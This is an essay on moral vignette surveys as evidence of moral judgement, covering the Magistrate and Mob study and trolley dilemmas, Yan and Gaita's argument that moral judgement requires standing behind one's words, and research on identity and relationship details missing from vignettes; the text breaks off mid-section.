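# Survey vignettes as measures of moral judgement

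## What a moral vignette survey asks and records

In a moral vignette survey, researchers give people a short written description of an imaginary case, called a vignette, and ask everyone the same question about it. They record each person's answer, or verdict, as a rating, a yes or no, or a choice between options. Psychologists use these surveys to learn how people tell right from wrong, and sociologists use them to study social norms. Philosophers adopted them later in a movement called experimental philosophy, which tests philosophers' claims about what people find intuitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, surveys have been that movement's dominant method for the past few decades.

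Philosophers are interested in these surveys because books on ethics are full of claims about what people think, such as "intuitively, this would be wrong" or "we would judge that he may do it". Doris and Stich (2005) complained that nobody gets far into the ethics literature "without stubbing one's toe on empirical claims", and they wanted systematic research to settle those claims. A vignette survey seems the obvious tool because it costs little, puts exactly the same case before hundreds of people, and lets the researcher change one detail while keeping the rest the same.

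### The Magistrate and the Mob

In one much-discussed item, someone has committed a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish somebody at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, but they can prevent the riot by framing an innocent man. Participants read that the authorities did frame him, then answered whether this was the right thing to do.

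In 2008, the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias reported the answers of American undergraduates of mainly European descent and Chinese undergraduates living in China. According to Fitzpatrick (2014) in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, the Americans tended to say that the authorities had not done the right thing. The Chinese students tended to say that the authorities had done the right thing, and that the townspeople were responsible for the innocent man's punishment.

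Doris and Plakias wanted the result for an argument about moral realism, the view that moral questions have objective answers which careful inquiry can discover. Realists often expect well-informed, rational and impartial people to agree on those answers, and they explain lasting disagreement by mistakes of fact, irrationality or self-interest. The survey therefore included factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer from being punished and whether the riots would have caused pain and suffering. The two groups' answers to these did not differ significantly. Doris and Plakias concluded that factual disagreement could not easily explain the moral difference. They also thought that partiality could not explain it, since the case was imaginary and neither group had anything to gain. This part of their argument relied on the respondents' distance from the case, which critics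 of the method consider a weakness.

The evidence from this well-known study is limited. Doris and Plakias cited it as an unpublished manuscript by Peng, Doris, Nichols and Stich, and Fitzpatrick's account gives the direction of the difference without averages or group sizes. In a passage that Yan quotes in *On Experimental Philosophy, Morality and Meaning* (2016), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah makes a weaker claim than Fitzpatrick, writing that Chinese students were much more likely than American students to consider the punishment justified. This would be true even if most of the Chinese students had condemned the framing, as long as a larger minority of them than of the American students had accepted it.

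Later cross-cultural work on similar cases has relied heavily on runaway trolleys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites early studies that found no cultural variation and a few later ones that found differences (one among Americans, Russians and Chinese, another between English and Chinese respondents). It also cites a 2022 study of 45 countries, in which people found it less acceptable to cause a death as a means of preventing greater harm than as a side effect. These studies can't replace a replication of the Magistrate study, because a trolley case has no courts, officials or ethnic violence, any of which might have divided the students.

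### From the page to the average

The researcher can't see much of what happens between the printed case and the recorded verdict. In the model set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the participant reads the text and forms a mental picture of the story. While still reading, she begins to interpret it, judging what the characters believe and intend and whether they are behaving well. Then she reads the question and forms a picture of what the researcher wants to know. She arrives at an answer, but before marking it on the scale she may adjust it to avoid an implication she doesn't like or to bring it closer to what she thinks the researcher hopes to hear.

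A difference between two groups can arise at any of these stages. In the Magistrate case, one student may picture the innocent man spending a week in jail while another pictures him being hanged. Students who picture the same punishment may disagree about whether saving many lives excuses a false conviction. If they agree on that too, they may still interpret "the right thing to do" differently, or one of them may hesitate to criticise officials on a questionnaire. The survey's factual questions only partly address the first possibility, because students who all agree that the innocent man would suffer may still imagine very different amounts of suffering.

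The best-studied example concerns judgements of whether someone acted intentionally. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe had people read about someone who adopts a policy to raise profits, knowing that it will also affect the environment and not caring either way. Participants were much more likely to say that he had caused the side effect intentionally when it was harmful than when it was beneficial. Researchers have replicated the finding dozens of times but still disagree about which stage of responding produces it, and the ratings are consistent with three explanations. Knobe argues that the effect arises in the judgement itself, because moral evaluation is part of the ordinary concept of intention. Others argue that it arises earlier, in how readers picture the harm, for instance as something the man knowingly accepts in exchange for profit. A third explanation is that it arises when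 participants report their answers. They think the side effect was unintentional in both versions, but call the harm intentional because they don't want to seem to excuse the man.

Next the researcher averages each group's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scale runs from 1, "completely wrong", to 7, "completely right". If the Americans average 2.5 and the Chinese students 3.5, the Chinese students judge the framing less harshly, but both groups still condemn it on average. If the averages are 3 and 5, the groups fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. A reader who learns only that the difference was significant can't tell which of these happened, and the argument about moral realism depends much more on the second. An average also hides how opinion is spread. A mean of 4 can come from a hundred people who all answer 4, or from fifty who answer 1 and fifty who answer 7.

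In the last step, researchers report the average as what "Americans" or "people" judge, or as "the intuition" about the case. Philosophers then treat it much as a scientist treats a measurement. In 1974 Peter Singer described this way of thinking, in which particular moral judgements are "data against which moral theories are to be tested" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*). Deciding whose judgements should count is also difficult. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Moral Psychology* (2006), points out that people without philosophical training may miss what is at stake in a case, while people with the training probably already favour one of the theories under test. The respondents in the Magistrate study were undergraduates, who are cheap to recruit, but generalising from them to "people" requires a separate argument.

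### Where the method comes from

One of the method's two main sources is the factorial survey, which Peter Rossi developed in sociology. It varies several details of a vignette at random so that the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the verdict. Rossi studied social judgements, such as how people rank the standing of different households, and treated his respondents as informants about shared standards.

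The other line comes from moral philosophy, where the cases were first used as steps in an argument. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) traces the history. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it matters morally whether a person intends a harm or merely foresees it. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto one where a single man is working. Foot expected her readers to agree "without hesitation" that he may steer towards the one. She compared this with cases that seem plainly wrong, such as killing a man and using his organs to save five patients. She used the contrast to argue that the doctrine matters less than the difference between avoiding injury and bringing aid. The Magistrate case comes from the same essay, where a judge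 can stop a riot only by framing an innocent person.

Judith Jarvis Thomson later wrote the two best-known variants. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to divert the trolley from five workers to one. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a fat man off a footbridge into its path. Like the Magistrate case, these are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person or a few would prevent harm to more. Researchers usually call accepting the smaller harm the utilitarian response, whatever the respondent's reason for it.

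Psychologists turned these cases into test items. Bauman and colleagues counted at least 136 behavioural-science publications since 2000 that explicitly discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported original studies using the problems as stimuli. Foot needed her reader's agreement to take the next step in her argument, and a reader who disagreed could say why and stop there. Survey researchers instead record disagreement as another data point.

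Around the same time, psychologists began to concentrate on people's moral judgements and ask less about their reasons. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the field before trolley problems became common, had used the story of Heinz, a man who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, to study how people explained their judgements. As Bauman and colleagues recount, later researchers came to suspect that such explanations were often made up after the fact.

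### Wrong, permissible, punishable

Respondents in a vignette study answer one particular question, and small changes in wording can turn it into a different question. Researchers still tend to describe the results as being about "moral judgement" in general.

"Was it wrong to frame the man?" asks respondents to evaluate the act, and usually allows answers in degrees. "Was it permissible?" asks only whether the authorities were allowed to frame him. Someone who answers yes may still think another course would have been better. "Was it the right thing to do?", the wording in Fitzpatrick's account, is more ambiguous. Someone who answers no may mean that morality forbids the framing, or only that it wasn't the authorities' best option.

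Whether the officials should be punished is a question about how other people should respond to the act, so it brings in excuses, deterrence and the law. One respondent might think that the officials did wrong, but under a pressure that would make prison unfair. Another might think that they did right but should stand trial anyway, because no legal system should let officials frame people. In answering "What would you have done?", respondents make a prediction or a resolution about themselves, whereas in answering the other questions they make a third-party judgement, a judgement of what someone else did or may do. A respondent can consistently answer, "I'd have framed him, and it would have been wrong."

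In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral psychology reports that respondents of lower socioeconomic status were more inclined to say that he should be "stopped or punished", and more inclined to deny that such behaviour would be "OK" in a country where it was customary. The first answer is about whether others should interfere, and the second is about whether custom can make an act acceptable. A respondent could think the act wrong and still say that the man should not be stopped or punished, because it was done in private.

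The same entry describes a dispute that involves this sort of gap. Surveys by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found white southerners in the United States more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to insults and other affronts. Doris and Stich, who co-wrote the entry, interpret this as real moral disagreement. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser reply that it shows only a difference in how strongly the two groups disapprove. A justification scale alone is badly suited to settling the dispute, because the same shift in ratings could come from people who think such violence is permissible or from people who think it is wrong but less seriously so.

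People can also answer differently for themselves than for someone else. The philosopher Dan Weijers asked people about the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would supply any pleasant experience for life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on experimental moral philosophy, respondents choosing for somebody else were more likely to say that a life plugged into the machine would be better. His question concerned a good life rather than right and wrong, so the result is indirect evidence about moral judgements.

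Translation also complicates comparisons like the one between American and Chinese students. Emma Buchtel and colleagues found that the usual Mandarin equivalent of "immoral" applies mainly to behaviour that people see as uncivilised, while the English word often applies to harmful behaviour. Two groups who answer the same question in different languages can therefore be judging different things.

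Asking more than one question partly remedies this, as the Magistrate study shows. The answers to the first question alone suggest that the Chinese students were untroubled by the framing of an innocent man. But they also blamed the townspeople for it, which Fitzpatrick takes as a sign that they cared about the man's liberty. On his reading, both groups value individual liberty and communal harmony but disagree about how to trade one against the other, which is a narrower disagreement than the headline result implies.

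### Reliability, validity and realism

Debates about whether a survey measures anything useful rely on a few technical terms. *Reliability* is how far the same person gives the same answer when asked again or in an equivalent way. If a student rates the framing 2 on Monday and 6 three weeks later, with no new information about the case, that counts against the item's reliability. *Construct validity* is whether an instrument measures what it is said to measure. If respondents condemn the framing mainly because they dislike the police, the item is measuring attitudes to the police. An item can be highly reliable and have no construct validity. For example, if a survey asked how many people the riot would kill, respondents would answer "many" every time, but only because they had read the vignette.

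*External validity* concerns whether a result holds outside the study, for other cases, people and settings. An example is whether students who approve of the imaginary framing would also defend a real court that had knowingly convicted an innocent man. Bauman and colleagues connect external validity to three forms of realism. A study has *experimental realism* when it engages participants and they take it seriously, as when someone hesitates over her answer because the innocent man's fate bothers her. It has *mundane realism* when it resembles ordinary life, so a story about a manager deciding whom to lay off has more of it than one about a bystander at a railway switch. It has *psychological realism* when it triggers the same mental processes as its real-world counterpart, as when a story about a betrayal provokes the kind of anger that a real betrayal does.

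Bauman and colleagues accept that an artificial experiment may still be a good test of a theory if the process under study actually occurs in it. They compare this to using fruit flies to study humans. Flies are useful for studying human genetics because DNA works in basically the same way in both species, but useless for studying human bones because flies have none. The dispute over vignettes is largely about whether judging an imaginary case involves the same process as judging a real one.

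### What critics say is missing

Critics of the method hold that a verdict lacks four things which belong to moral judgement elsewhere in life.

- Reasons: a respondent who marks 6 for the framing doesn't have to say what makes it right, and nobody can ask her.
- Action: she doesn't have to sign the false charge, face the mob or do anything else on the strength of her answer.
- Particular people: the innocent man is no one's brother or neighbour, and she has no history with him or with the town.
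- Seriousness: she can mark a number without meaning it. This is the centre of Yan's objection to the Magistrate study, which draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that a morally serious person stands behind her words and is ready to live by them.

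## The argument that moral judgement requires standing behind one's words

Hektor Yan develops the complaint about seriousness in *On Experimental Philosophy, Morality and Meaning*. He takes his main ideas from Raimond Gaita, an Australian philosopher who thinks moral philosophers pay too much attention to principles of conduct and too little to what it means to wrong someone.

In *Good and Evil*, Gaita (2004) holds that a serious moral judgement requires more than a speaker who is honest and paying attention. His model is Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues keeps telling people to speak for themselves. Gaita thinks they could do so sincerely and still produce "mere words" if what they said had no roots in how they think and live.

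In one of Gaita's examples, a man who is deeply bitter about something asks us what we think. We believe he is confused, and we have thought carefully about such matters before, but we are too weary to engage with his bitterness. Gaita says the man could justifiably get angry if we just recited our old thoughts to him, even if they were relevant and we still believed them, because we would not be "present" in what we said. By contrast, a scientist who has lost interest in her subject can still tell people what it has found, as long as her memory is good and she hasn't been out of touch for too long. Gaita thinks that in ethics, what someone has to say depends on the life she speaks from. He concludes that a machine could not converse with us at all, because it has no life to speak from.

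### The argument in steps

Yan's argument, with the ideas it takes from Gaita filled in, runs roughly like this:

1. A judgement is a moral one only if the person makes it on moral grounds. Someone who avoids lying only because "a liar needs a good memory" (a proverb that Yan cites) has not judged that lying is wrong.
2. Seeing an act as seriously wrong includes refusing to treat it as one of the options.
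3. Someone who judges seriously stands behind the judgement. She speaks for herself and is ready to live by what she says.
4. Her concern is with the person who suffered the wrong, and not only with a broken principle.
5. In moral thought, nobody can fully separate what a person understands from the way she understands and expresses it.
6. In a vignette survey, researchers present the terrible act as something to evaluate, and they record the same number whatever the respondent's grounds are and whether or not she stands behind her answer.
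7. So the recorded verdicts are a mixture of moral judgements and other things. (This follows from 1 and 6.)
8. So no impersonal instrument can reach the meaning that a moral judgement has for the person who makes it. (This needs 3, 5 and 6, with 2 and 4 in support.)

Most of the work is in steps 2 to 5, and Gaita and Yan explain each of them through examples.

### Things a serious person won't consider

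According to Gaita, a sane person who sits down in a restaurant never considers whether the cook will poison her. She doesn't estimate the chance or even believe that it is extremely low, and if the thought did occur to her, a low probability wouldn't help. He thinks morality has similar cases, in which a serious person rules out an act before weighing anything.

Gaita's main example is a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In her 1958 paper *Modern Moral Philosophy*, she described someone who thinks, "in advance", that it is open to question whether to rule out procuring the judicial execution of an innocent person. She wrote that such a person "shows a corrupt mind". Gaita explains that "in advance" means before being in a situation that might tempt one to do it. So Anscombe meant people who treat the matter as open while they are calm and safe, not a frightened official who gives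 way while a mob is at the door.

A student filling in the Magistrate questionnaire is in that position. The researchers invite her to say that punishing an innocent man was right, as if this were an ordinary answer. If she finds the idea unthinkable, the best she can do is mark the bottom of the scale, which is also what someone would mark after carefully weighing the deaths and firmly deciding against the officials.

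Yan uses an idea about moral identity to explain why refusing to consider an act is part of seeing that it is wrong, rather than just a habit that good people have. He argues that a person must keep something fixed to hold an ethical position at all, and that others couldn't ascribe a position to someone who would give up anything. He uses a case of Gaita's in which a man robs a woman and slashes her baby, who dies. Suppose somebody responds that most people would call this evil, but that it all depends, since a certain kind of utilitarian might excuse it in very unusual circumstances and another culture might see it differently. Yan says he can't tell whom he is dealing with, because anyone could have given that reply.

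This describes evasive answers well, but it doesn't show that a person's moral limits are the correct ones. Gaita himself describes how such limits change. Until the 1970s, philosophers took an argument to be refuted if it implied that parents may kill a healthy three-week-old baby. Later some philosophers defended that conclusion, and students learned to find it arguable. Gaita deplores the change and thinks that an earlier shift in the culture made the arguments persuasive. But plenty of serious people once found marriage between races unthinkable, and few would now regret that this changed. Gaita accepts that such limits are not absolute. The argument about surveys needs only the claim that serious people have such limits and that a rating scale can't record them.

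Researchers could probably fix part of this by adding an answer such as "nobody should even consider doing this", which would separate people who refused to weigh the framing from people who weighed it and said no.

Gaita's view of politics would be harder to fit onto a questionnaire. He thinks that governments will do evil when this is necessary to defend the conditions that make their people a people, that their citizens will mostly consent, and that none of this *justifies* the evil. (Saving lives, however many, is not enough reason, in his view, so the riot in the Magistrate case wouldn't qualify.) Someone with this view, asked whether officials did the right thing in such an emergency, would have to answer no, which wouldn't show that she expected them to do it and, in a way, consented to it.

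### Blackboard conclusions

Gaita calls an argument that nobody stands behind a "blackboard conclusion". It seems inescapable as long as we look at the steps written on the board, but nobody can seriously assert it. He is criticising a kind of moral scepticism which holds that our sense of good and evil may be a fraud by the weak against the strong. Gaita points out that philosophers hardly ever put forward this view in their own names. They attribute it to a character, such as Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, or to an imaginary person who is "committed to rationality".

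Gaita asks the reader to picture a tutorial in which everybody knows that one of the students has been the victim of a terrible evil. The tutor invites the group to consider whether the terribleness of evil might be an illusion. Gaita says the others would be outraged if the tutor didn't mean it and horrified if he did.

Gaita's argument doesn't apply directly to survey respondents. A student who approves of framing the innocent man isn't denying that evil is real, and may well think that letting many people die in a riot would be the greater evil. But she may still work out an answer that she isn't prepared to stand behind. One student might reason that many deaths are worse than one false conviction, mark a 6, and find that she could never repeat this to the man's mother. Another might mark a 6 and be willing to say it to the mother, with great regret. The survey would record the same answer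 for both. How many respondents are like the first student is an empirical question, and Gaita's book has no evidence about it.

It is also hard to see what could count as a counterexample to the original claim about sceptics. Gaita says he knows of no one, including Nietzsche, who has seriously asserted this kind of scepticism. But he also says that anyone who did would be corrupt, and that we would take their corruption to be the reason the argument persuaded them.

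### Remorse and the person wronged

During the Second World War, a Dutch woman sheltered three Jews in her home. She also had a part in a conspiracy to assassinate Hitler, which would be in danger if the Nazis found her guests, so before long she asked them to go. Within days, the Nazis had killed all three in a concentration camp. Gaita describes a television interview for the series *The World at War* in which the woman said that her greatest reason for hating Hitler was that he had turned her into a murderess.

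Gaita agrees that no court would convict her. He even says that nobody could seriously call her a murderess, including the relatives of the three people who died. Yet he doesn't dispute what she says about herself. He regards remorse as a way of understanding what one has done, and thinks hers was a clear-sighted response to those three people and what happened to them.

To show that remorse is about the victim, Gaita imagines remorseful people who talk like moral theorists. One says, "My God what have I done? I have diminished the stock of happiness." Another is aghast at having violated a social compact. Gaita says these sound like parodies because the individual victim who haunts the wrongdoer is missing. Yan cites the passage to support his own argument.

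The parodies don't refute any theory. A utilitarian can fairly reply that a theory can explain what makes an act wrong without describing what the wrongdoer should feel or say. A surgeon who kills a patient through carelessness will grieve over the patient and not over the hygiene rules, but the rules may still explain why what she did was careless.

The Dutch woman's case is a bigger problem for surveys than the parodies are. If researchers turned her story into a vignette and asked, "Did she murder them?", presumably almost everyone would answer no, and on Gaita's account they would be right. Her own judgement would never show up in the results, because only she is in a position to make it. Her judgement differs from theirs though neither is mistaken, so a third-party judgement is not always just a more detached version of the one the person involved would make.

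Remorse shows that a moral judgement is about a real person and what happened to them, but feeling remorse can't be a requirement on all moral judgement. Most people who condemn murder have never killed anybody, and their condemnation isn't defective for that reason.

### Ivan Ilyich and Caius

In Tolstoy's novella *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, a dying judge remembers a syllogism from his logic textbook: Caius is a man, men are mortal, therefore Caius is mortal. He had always accepted it as correct about Caius, who was man in the abstract. But Ivan Ilyich had been little Vanya, with a mother and father and a striped leather ball, and he had never felt that the syllogism applied to him.

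Ivan has known for decades that he will die. Yan takes the scene to show that someone can accept a fact without understanding its meaning. Without this gap, he argues, we could expect to settle questions of value by discovering more facts.

Gaita makes a similar point about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Hannah Arendt reported that Eichmann, standing under the gallows, used the stock phrases of a funeral speech and "forgot" that the funeral was his own. He knew that he was about to die. In Gaita's view, he had lost contact with the meaning of his death, and his clichés *were* that failure rather than a symptom of some false belief.

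This is what Gaita and Yan mean when they say that form and content are inseparable in moral thought. In science they separate easily. If a biologist describes animals sentimentally, her colleagues can ignore the tone and check whether the claims are true. Gaita contrasts this with someone who lights a candle every year on the anniversary of a dog's death. He thinks that this is sentimental, and that its being sentimental is the main thing wrong with it, since the owner need not believe anything false about dogs. (Some dog owners will disagree with him about the candle. But they would be disagreeing about whether the gesture is sentimental, which is the sort of criticism he says we can't do without.)

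In *The Moral Philosophy of Raimond Gaita and Some Questions of Method*, Wynn (2009) summarises Gaita's account of how people come to see moral meanings that more facts won't reveal: some moral values come to light through the witness of people who live them out, and emotions are themselves forms of thought. Gaita's example is a nun he met as a young man working in a psychiatric hospital. She treated incurably ill patients, whom even their families had abandoned, without a trace of condescension. He says that this proved to him that they were fully his equals, but he can explain what that means only by describing how she behaved.

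A researcher who converts an answer into a 6 keeps only the proposition that the officials did right. If form and content are inseparable here, the researcher has also discarded part of the thought.

Avner Baz, a defender of ordinary language philosophy, made a related criticism of surveys about knowledge, as Yan reports it. Respondents read about someone who has good reasons for a belief that turns out true only by luck, then choose between "REALLY KNOWS" and "ONLY BELIEVES". Outside a survey, people use the word "know" in a wider context that helps to settle what they are doing with it. Baz argues that respondents lack that context and so can't apply the word as they normally would. The same could be true of "they did the right thing". Someone who says this at a public inquiry is defending the officials, while someone who says it to one of the officials in private might mean it as comfort.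 Baz's criticism seems easier to deal with than Yan's, because researchers can at least describe a situation in which somebody has to say the words.

### The weaker claim and the stronger claim

Yan concludes that experimental philosophers' research on moral intuitions neglects "some fundamental characteristics of moral thinking". This could mean that a rating scale can't separate moral grounds from prudential ones, so the data mix the two. It could also mean, more strongly, that no impersonal instrument can capture moral meaning, however well researchers design it.

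Yan needs very little of Gaita for the weaker claim. It is enough that a moral judgement requires moral grounds and that the scale doesn't record grounds. Suppose two students both rate the framing at 2. One thinks it monstrous to punish a man for something he didn't do. The other thinks it a foolish risk, because such secrets come out and the next riot will be worse. Doris and Plakias pointed out that their respondents had nothing to gain from the case, but this doesn't exclude the second student, who is being prudent on the officials' behalf and can read "the right thing to do" as the prudent thing for them to do.

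This is a common worry about construct validity, and researchers can address it with standard methods. They could write a second version of the vignette in which the framing is certain to stay secret. If approval rises, fear of discovery explained some of the original disapproval. They could also ask people for their reasons, although people may not report them accurately.

The remedies require someone to decide which grounds count as moral. A utilitarian would say that the deaths in the riot are a moral ground for the framing, and perhaps the most important one. Anscombe would say that being willing to weigh them shows what is wrong with the respondent. Anyone who sorts the answers must take a side on this. But this is as much a problem for Yan as for the researchers, since he can't call the data a mixture without drawing the same line.

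Yan anticipates the remedies in a note, where he imagines a defender of experimental philosophy asking for more refined experiments that can separate moral from non-moral justifications. He replies that a lot depends on whether an approach that "presupposes a clear distinction between subjects and objects" is suited to understanding morality. This reply effectively concedes that better experiments might answer the weaker claim, unless the stronger one is also true.

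The stronger claim depends on step 3, about standing behind one's words, and step 5, about form and content. If it is true, no improvement in survey design will help, because a survey with a longer story, higher stakes and a box for reasons would still produce a record that researchers could code and average without having a conversation with anyone. But there is reason to doubt that the premises support such a broad conclusion.

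Gaita saw the Dutch woman only on television, and he knew of Eichmann's last words from Arendt's book. He also invents a man who irritably pushes aside an old beggar, accidentally kills him, and can no longer live with himself. The description is short, but Gaita clearly expects his readers to see the meaning of what the man did. Yan relies on a novella in the same way. So recordings, second-hand reports and fiction can convey moral meaning, at least when a person's voice comes through. An average is much less likely to convey it, because nobody stands behind a mean of 3.5. The stronger claim is plausible about group averages and bare ratings, but much less plausible as a claim about everything an empirical researcher might collect.

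### Intuitions, moralising and elitism

A defender of the surveys could raise three objections to this argument. The first is that experimental philosophers study pre-reflective intuitions, meaning people's reactions to a case before they have thought it through, and never claimed to be studying serious moral judgement.

Yan holds that there is something distinctive about moral reasoning, and this would give him an answer. A quick reaction to a story about an innocent man doesn't become a *moral* intuition just because the story has a moral subject. Gaita would add that the whole idea of pre-reflective intuitions is condescending. Philosophers talk as though people outside philosophy had only raw intuitions, and so ignore more than two thousand years of reflection that was neither intuition nor theory. (This hits philosophers who consult their own intuitions in an armchair just as hard, so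 Yan's argument is no help to them.)

How well the answer works depends on what the survey is for. A psychologist studying first reactions can accept all of this and carry on. But Doris and Plakias wanted evidence of disagreement that would persist among informed, rational and impartial people, and first reactions are poor evidence of that. Even so, Yan hasn't shown that serious people would agree. In the preface to the second edition, Gaita concedes that a morally serious person may doubt whether we need the concept of evil at all.

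The second objection is that the argument is moralising, because it amounts to a criticism of people for being unserious when it should be a criticism of a method. One reader of Gaita makes a sharp version of this objection in a blog post, *Gaita (5)* (2023). The blogger thinks that most philosophical uses of "serious" beg the question, and that philosophers use the word when they have run out of arguments. Calling a view "not serious" is a refusal to engage with it and does not show that it is false.

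Gaita replies that he can't be begging any question when he calls the sceptic corrupt, because he isn't making a move in an argument. He may be right, but then nobody can use the accusation as a premise in an argument against surveys, which is a problem for Yan. Anscombe's remark expresses how she regards people who find the framing debatable, but it doesn't show that their answers are bad data.

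Yan's point about moral identity is stronger, because it doesn't require him to blame anyone. A respondent who ticks a box has done what the researchers asked, and she may be an entirely serious person who had no opportunity to show it. Read this way, the argument is about the conditions under which people answer, and the charge of moralising doesn't apply. The charge does apply to parts of Gaita's last chapter, where he rejects scepticism for its "wickedness" and says that this rejection needn't wait for anyone to show that scepticism is incoherent.

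The third objection is that the picture is elitist. If only people with Socratic self-discipline make real moral judgements, most of humanity doesn't make any. The same blog post accuses Gaita of using words like "seriousness" and "lucidity" as clubs to beat the unworthy, and suggests that kindness and forbearance may need no reflection.

If elitism means favouring the educated or the clever, the charge is unfair. Gaita says there are no moral whizz-kids and no Nobel Prize discoveries in ethics, and that someone can hold a distinguished chair in moral philosophy while being foolish and wicked. The people he learns from, none of whom is in the book for being learned, are a nun, a woman on television, and a prisoner in Auschwitz named Charles, who got up in the night to clean a dying boy "with the tenderness of a mother".

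One version of the objection is harder for Gaita to answer. People make moral judgements casually all the time. Someone reads over breakfast that a minister has lied, says "that's disgraceful", and turns the page. She may never think of it again, but it would be strange to deny that she made a moral judgement. Gaita's standard picks out only *serious* moral judgements. A survey that captures casual ones still measures something real, but it would be a mistake to report the results as judgements people would stand by.

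### Judging strangers

Nearly everything that seems impersonal about a vignette survey is also true of a jury trial. A juror has never met the defendant or the victim and learns about the events from other people's descriptions. She answers a question in somebody else's wording, with only a couple of permitted answers, and in many courts nobody asks for her reasons. We still expect jurors to judge seriously and believe that they often do. If we are right, impersonality alone does not rule out serious judgement.

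Some jurors have to decide whether a man used reasonable force against a burglar, or whether a killer deserves to die. It is hard to see how they could do so without judging morally, even though a guilty verdict is a legal finding and often depends on plain facts.

Gaita can't dismiss the example, because one of the three experiences behind his book comes from a courtroom. At Eichmann's trial in 1961, some people wanted a show trial, but the presiding judge, Moshe Landau, insisted that its only purpose was to do justice. Gaita admires this because Landau held that justice was owed even to Eichmann. Landau was judging a stranger under impersonal rules, and Gaita treats his conduct as a model of moral seriousness.

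Yan could answer that the impersonality was never the real problem. The juror knows that a real man may go to prison because of her verdict. She has sworn an oath, and the other jurors can ask her to explain herself before they vote. None of this is true of the student with the questionnaire. This answer seems right, but it changes the stronger claim considerably. The obstacle is now that respondents aren't answerable to anyone and their answers have no consequences, and both of these are matters of degree. Researchers can tell people that they will have to defend their ratings to the rest of the group, or give them a decision that affects a real person, and see whether the answers change.

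## People, relationships and history missing from short cases

By the end of a trial, a juror has heard the defendant's name and age, seen his face, and learned how he knew the victim and what had happened between them. A survey respondent is usually told none of this about the people in a vignette. The text of the footbridge case in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024), a French study, mentions "you", five workmen and a stranger "who happens to be very large". It includes his size because his body will stop the trolley, but it gives him no name, age, race or family, no past with the workmen, and no tie to the person who may push him.

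Critics call vignettes impersonal because they leave out much of what we know when we judge people in ordinary life. We know who did something, where and when, we can often work out why, and we may have a relationship with the people involved. Schein (2020), in *The Importance of Context in Moral Judgments*, describes a gap between "morality as experienced and morality as studied". Whether the gap matters depends on how adding the missing details affects verdicts. Researchers have tested some of these details much better than others.

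### Age, sex and race

In *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers*, Hester and Gray (2020) counted how often moral vignettes specify people's age, sex and race. In a collection of 52 widely used trolley-type dilemmas, 46% gave the rough age of everyone involved, 6% gave everyone's sex, and none gave everyone's race. Every character whose sex was given was male. A collection of 91 vignettes about a wider range of wrongs gave everyone's sex (56%) and age (64%) more often, but again none gave everyone's race. Hester and Gray also reviewed 48 articles on whether people judge a harm differently when it is a means rather than a side effect. Only one examined the identity of the people in the cases.

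Readers probably picture a particular kind of person even when a vignette doesn't describe one. Hester and Gray argue from research on other tasks that American respondents mostly imagine white men, because people tend to model others on themselves and American culture treats white men as the default. In their own unpublished data, people who imagined "a man" or "a woman" mostly pictured someone in early or middle adulthood, and they pictured the women as younger. So a researcher who changes "he" to "she" may also be changing the character's age. The act described can also suggest who is involved. Most readers of a story about domestic abuse will imagine a man hurting a woman, and their ratings may partly express a view about how men should treat women.

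Hester and Gray use pairs of sentences to show how much identity can matter. One pair describes "someone" undressing in a public park, then a two-year-old doing the same. Another describes someone wanting money to babysit a child, then a grandmother wanting money to babysit her granddaughter. The pairs are persuasive, but they are examples for readers to try on themselves, and Hester and Gray picked them because they expected a difference.

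*Navigating Between Punishment, Avoidance, and Instruction*, by White, Schaller and colleagues, reports four experimental studies with 2,085 participants. Adults were more inclined to avoid adult wrongdoers, and more inclined to explain to child wrongdoers why their actions were wrong. This finding concerns how to respond to a wrong, so it bears more on "Should he be punished?" than on "Was it wrong?"

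Hester and Gray's evidence on race comes mainly from studies of other social judgements. They cite research in which men with more Afrocentric features received harsher criminal sentences, whether they were Black or white. Such findings make it likely that race would change some verdicts on vignettes, but their review describes no experiment that adds race to a trolley problem. They also say that identity won't affect every result.

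Testing every combination of character and respondent characteristics would be very expensive. Hester and Gray give the example of an experiment with three conditions that also accounts for the race and sex of both the character and the respondent, and for the respondent's religion and politics. These characteristics make 64 combinations, so with 50 people per combination in each condition, the experiment would need 9,600 people. Hester and Gray prefer to use theory to choose which details to vary. A study of infidelity, for instance, should probably vary the sex of the unfaithful partner.

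Even a vignette with all these details wouldn't be about a particular person. "Black", "female" and "aged 34" identify groups someone belongs to, and many people fit the description. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, a paper on stereotyping, discusses the common view that we owe it to people to see them as individuals. Such labels could make that harder, since stereotypes are about the groups they identify. Nor do they supply the individual victim who, on Gaita's account, haunts a remorseful person.

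### How two people are related

The most thorough test of a detail missing from short cases concerns the relationship between the people involved. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) first asked 423 Americans, representative of the country in age, race and gender, to rate how far 20 common relationships should serve functions such as care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating, on a scale from −100 to +100. On average, participants rated care at 92 for romantic partners and 25 for housemates. For a boss and an employee, they rated care at 8 and hierarchy at 85.

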